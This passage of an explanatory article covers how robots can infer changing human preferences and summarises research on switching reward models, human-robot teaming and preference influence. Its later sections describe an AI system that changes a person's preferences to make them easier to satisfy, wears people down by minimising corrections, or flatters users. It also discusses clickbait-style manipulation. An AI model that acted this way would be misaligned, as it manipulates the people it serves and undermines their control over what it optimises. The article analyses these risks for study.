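Increasing the memory from five to ten adds three detours and removes about two fifths of the errors. The best memory length depends on how often people change their minds, which the designer would have to guess.

### Allowing for a switch

The robot can avoid much of this trade-off by keeping all its evidence and allowing for the possibility that w has changed. Before each trip it moves a little probability from each weight to the others. Suppose it assumes a 5% chance of a switch per trip, with the other two weights equally likely. After ten direct paths and one wide detour, it still gives w = 0 a probability of 61%. If the next path is direct, that rises to 86%, and the robot has treated the detour as a slip. A second detour would instead raise the probability of w = 3 to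 76%.

Even if the assumed switching rate is only one in a thousand trips, the robot still favours w = 3 after three detours. If the robot instead assumes that w is fixed, the ten direct paths make w = 3 about 200 trillion times less likely than w = 0, and the detours have to outweigh all of that evidence. The switching robot starts every trip with at least a small probability on each weight, so the detours have much less to outweigh.

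The drawback is that the robot always keeps some doubt. At a 5% switching rate, its confidence in w = 1 levels off at about 89%, however many slight detours the person takes in a row. The example also suits the method unusually well, because the change is sudden and the new weight is already on the list. If w rose gradually from 0 to 0.6, the robot would have no correct value to switch to.

### Methods for changing rewards

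Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, analyses a smoother kind of forgetting. Many learning algorithms take smaller and smaller steps so that their estimates settle down. Krishnamurthy's algorithm keeps the step size constant, so a new observation counts as much late in the process as it did at the start. A theorem from 2021 describes what happens when the true reward function jumps at random among several possibilities:

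- If the jumps are much rarer than the learning is fast, the algorithm in effect faces one fixed reward function at a time.
- If the jumps and the learning happen at a similar pace, the estimate follows the jumps.
- If the jumps are much faster, the algorithm learns an average of the reward functions, weighted by how much time the agent spends with each.

The average weight can be one the person never holds. Someone who alternates quickly between w = 0 and w = 3, spending equal time on each, would look like a person with w = 1.5. The best path for that weight is the slight detour, which is never the best path for this person.

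The algorithm works without information about how or when the reward jumps. However, its input is noisy gradients, which directly show how to increase the reward, and a robot watching someone carry a cup gets less informative data. Krishnamurthy's main application is inferring the goal of an adversary's radar. The theorem also describes the limit of very small steps, so it doesn't give the number of demonstrations a household robot would need.

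Krishnamurthy also covers an economic test of whether any fixed preference could explain a set of choices. Suppose someone buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, and later buys B when A would have cost less. No fixed preference explains both purchases if the person always wants more of each good and never errs. By Afriat's theorem, a fixed preference can explain a series of purchases exactly when the series contains no such contradiction, including longer circular ones. A robot could use this kind of test to detect that something has changed, but it would have to allow for people's mistakes, which can produce the same contradictions.

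Without some limit on how rewards change, the robot cannot identify the person's reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) builds on Cao and colleagues' result that one number per state remains undetermined even when the robot knows the person's policy exactly. If the reward can differ at every time step, one number remains undetermined for each state at each step, or 1,250 numbers in a grid with 25 squares and 50 steps. One reward function that always fits sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability at that moment, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation.

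Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards:

1. Start at the last time step and find the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain.
2. Place a switch at the beginning of that stretch.
3. Repeat the search from there until the stretches cover the whole period.

Each stretch extends as far back as possible, so no other explanation has fewer switches. The algorithm finds this minimum exactly and in a reasonable time.

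In a test on simulated agents in a five-by-five grid, the agents' rewards switched five times in 50 steps. The algorithm found an average of 1.1 switches with 200,000 trajectories, 3.5 with a million, and all five with eight million. With little data, it favors simpler explanations with fewer switches. That is a sensible way to fail, but a robot with ten demonstrations would almost certainly detect no change in the person's preferences.

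The switches must also come at the same steps in every trajectory, which makes the data requirement even stricter. This could suit a routine, such as an agent that explores, gets thirsty, looks for water and goes home, but not a person who changes their mind once about how to carry coffee.

For gradual change, Shehab and colleagues assume instead that the reward is always a mixture of a few unknown features whose weights vary over time. They compared this method with maximum-entropy learning of a single fixed reward and with an earlier method by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in which the weights drift by small random amounts at each step. The true weights in the test drifted in this way. After learning from the agent's exact policy, each method predicted behaviour in a grid with added walls and in one where some squares were hard to leave. The new method came closest to the true reward's performance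 in both. The drift method beat the fixed reward in the second grid but lost to it in the first, so allowing for change doesn't guarantee better predictions.

When a person's preference depends on whether the cup has a lid, a switching robot would mistake each lid change for a change of mind and take a few trips to catch up. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) includes a method, from 2019 work with Basu and others, that models the person as having several preference modes and learns what makes them switch. The robot learns from comparisons arranged in a hierarchy. Once it had learned that open cups put this person in a careful mode, it could take the wide detour on the first trip. This works only if the robot can observe whatever triggers the switch.

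### People with changing intentions

Robots can already follow some changes in what a person is trying to do. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025), ten people worked with a robot arm to assemble four pairs of tight-fitting connectors. The person lined up the parts in any order, and the robot pushed them together. The robot sometimes pushed in slightly the wrong place, and the person had to take hold of it and guide it.

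The robot tracked two kinds of intention from the person's wrist movements: which part they were reaching for, and whether they wanted to work separately or guide its arm. It used the same kind of switching model as in the coffee example. Thirty times a second, the model assumed a 99% chance that the intention was unchanged, which implies a new intention about every three seconds. If the robot inferred that the person wanted to guide it, it moved towards their hand, but it kept checking and backed off if the hand went elsewhere.

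Huang and colleagues had to balance lag against noise too. The robot concluded that a person was lining up a part only after the probability of this had stayed above 80% for two seconds. The delay kept it from reacting whenever a hand passed over a part on its way somewhere else.

| Measure | Person guides the robot throughout | Robot tracks intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 64 seconds | 167 seconds |
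| Average force by the person | 9.4 newtons | 1.0 newtons |
| Energy used by the person | 31.8 joules | 8.9 joules |
| Felt adaptable (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Felt safe (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.7 |

Tracking intentions saved people a lot of effort but took more than two and a half times as long, partly because the robot moved slowly near people. One participant said that guiding the arm felt safe because it wasn't moving on its own.

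The checking step helped when the robot misread someone's intention. In trials where it wrongly inferred that the person wanted to guide it, people applied an average force of 1.0 newtons with the checking step and 1.7 without it. But the robot could recognise only intentions from a list written in advance. People's immediate goals changed during the task, while the researchers neither changed nor measured how people weighed speed against effort or safety.

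### Adapting over repeated rounds

In *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026) had 32 people repeat a painting task with a robot arm. The robot mixed paint from two trays while the person fixed a workpiece in a vice, and either of them could then brush on the paint. The robot learned where each person moved and how long they took, starting with data from other people and updating its predictions after each round.

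The robot used what it learned to adjust both its schedule and its movements. If someone used their left hand to secure the workpiece, the robot could mix from the left tray earlier, before that hand got in the way. If the order of mixing was fixed, the robot took a longer path around the hand.

Each person did seven rounds with each of four robots: one adapted to the person's movements, one to their timing, one to both and one to neither. Adapting to movement significantly reduced how much the robot got in people's way, and adapting to timing significantly reduced the time taken. People preferred the robots that adapted to their movements.

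During training, Cuellar and colleagues told half the participants to use the left hand and half the right, taught half to brush quickly and half slowly, and had them practise until they were consistent. Their habits then stayed the same throughout, so the study shows that a robot can learn a stable habit over several rounds, but not that it can notice when the habit changes. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or reactions to the robot could shift people's behaviour, and suggest that a robot could ask about such shifts. A robot that has seen two unexpected detours could ask whether something has changed instead of waiting for a third.

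The system never adapted the one number that resembles a preference, which sets how much efficiency the robot gives up to keep its distance. This trade-off is like the one w represents in the coffee task. In demonstrations before the study, a low value let the robot risk getting in the person's way, while a very high value made it stand still until it had learned which hand they used. The researchers noticed that some participants seemed more comfortable near the robot than others, but the robot used the same trade-off for everyone.

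### When the robot causes the change

A robot that adapts to someone also influences them. Franklin and Ashton (2022) argue in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* that this influence can change people's preferences, and that robots influence people more than screens do because they are physically present. They cite experiments in which people changed their answers to match a group of robots, and followed health instructions more readily from a robot than from a tablet. They also cite work by Ariely and Norton on how actions can create preferences as well as reveal them. If a robot gets someone to behave differently, that person may come to prefer the new behaviour.

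Franklin and Ashton go further and claim that any change in behaviour a robot causes leads to new preferences. The evidence they cite doesn't establish this, because someone can agree with a group of robots to avoid standing out and go back to their own opinion afterwards. To show that a preference had changed, an experimenter would have to measure people's choices before they met the robot and again once it was gone, and compare them with the choices of people who had never worked with it. Franklin and Ashton report no such measurements for robots.

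A robot that learns as it works may change the behavior it is learning from. Suppose a robot carrying a drink keeps taking a slight detour around a laptop, and a person who used to push it further away stops pushing. They may have come to like the path, given up correcting it, or learned that the robot doesn't spill. Only the first is a new preference. If the robot always treats the lack of correction as approval, it becomes more confident in a path that its own behavior led the person to accept.

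Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. In their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, θ stands for everything about the person that affects how they judge outcomes, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition dynamics become

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action a can change the person's θ as well as the state s. The same event can then earn one reward under the old θ and a different reward under the new one. Sometimes a single policy is best under every θ the person could reach, and the change doesn't matter. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*. Somebody has to choose which θ should count, and more data about the person won't make the choice for them.

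Suppose that in the coffee task, the person starts with w = 3 and the robot will carry ten cups. If the robot takes the direct path three times without a spill, the person stops worrying and w drops to 0. Any other path leaves w unchanged.

| Robot's policy | Cost to the person as they feel it on each trip | Cost judged by w = 3 | Cost judged by w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the wide detour | 10 × 2.4 = 24 | 24 | 24 |
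| Always the direct path | 3 × 4.0 + 7 × 1.0 = 19 | 40 | 10 |

A robot that minimises the total cost, as the person feels it on each trip, will take the direct path. This upsets the person for three trips but makes them easier to please for the other seven. The robot changes the person because doing so lowers the total, even though nobody programmed it to change them. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than the best achievable average without it, the best policy over a long enough period always changes the person.

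Whether the robot influences the person depends on how many trips it plans for. Over six trips, the wide detour has a total penalty of 14.4 and the direct path 15, so the robot takes the detour and does not influence the person. Over seven trips, the direct path has the lower penalty. Planning over a shorter period can therefore prevent this influence, but it does not prevent harmful influence that has an immediate benefit. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts a click now and erodes the user's trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead would always choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead might account for the lost trust. They conclude that no single planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

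### Which preference counts?

The robot has to judge its policy by some preference, and the main candidates lead to different choices. The next table shows the choice each one leads to in the ten-trip example and Carroll and colleagues' main objection to using that preference.

| Preference used to judge the robot | Favoured path | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The person's initial preference | Wide detour | It can lock people into wishes they have outgrown |
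| Their current preference on each trip | Direct path | It rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Their final preference | Direct path | It ignores any objection the person had before the robot changed them |
| What they would have wanted without the robot | Wide detour | It gives up on helping people reach better preferences |
| What they would endorse on reflection | Depends on whether the worry was reasonable | Somebody has to decide what they would endorse |

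A robot scored by a person's initial preferences can't raise its score by manipulating the person into new ones, but it can still change the person as a side effect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would persuade him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he was. Asking him again later doesn't always solve the problem, because a person whom the system has kept in one frame of mind may repeat the same wish.

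The current preference has the advantage of belonging to the person living through the moment, while the final preference benefits from hindsight, since people often understand better afterwards what they wanted. Using either one gives the robot credit for changing what the person wants. The final preference is worse in this respect, because it gives no weight to the three trips the person spent worrying.

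An appeal to reflection would settle the coffee example if everyone agreed on the facts. If the robot never spills, the person has lost a needless fear, and most people would call the change an improvement. If it spills one cup in fifty, the person has become careless about the laptop. The example's numbers are the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make this point with other examples and conclude that the formal description of a problem may not contain enough information to determine which preference is legitimate. Even a correct choice still carries some risk, because the best policy under the endorsed preference may lead the person away from it, as with the poet.

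Existing training methods implicitly favour a person's preferences at a particular time. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise clicks over time to the current-preference objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Learning a reward function once and then optimising it resembles the initial-preference objective. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles the final-preference objective, which may help explain why such models flatter their users. By the same reasoning, a robot that learns its weights on the first day and never updates them serves the initial preference. A robot that learns to minimise the pushes it receives serves the current preference, and it could succeed by wearing people down.

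Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. The robot may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, the robot must reject any policy if another is no worse under every preference and better under at least one. Suppose that when the robot does nothing, the person fetches the coffee at a cost of 3 per trip, whatever w is. Always taking the wide detour passes, at a cost of 2.4 under both w = 3 and w = 0. Always taking the slight detour also passes, at 2.7 and 1.5. Always taking the direct path, which wears down the person's worry, fails because it costs 4.0 under w = 3. The rule doesn't decide between the two detours.

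If fetching the coffee cost the person only 2, all three paths would fail under w = 3 and the robot would have to stay still. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that satisfies strict rules against unwanted influence is to do nothing. Their examples are small, contain no human data, and assume that the robot already knows every preference the person could have and what would lead to each one. A real robot would have to learn all this from the same few demonstrations and pushes, and its designers would still have to decide which kinds of influence to allow.
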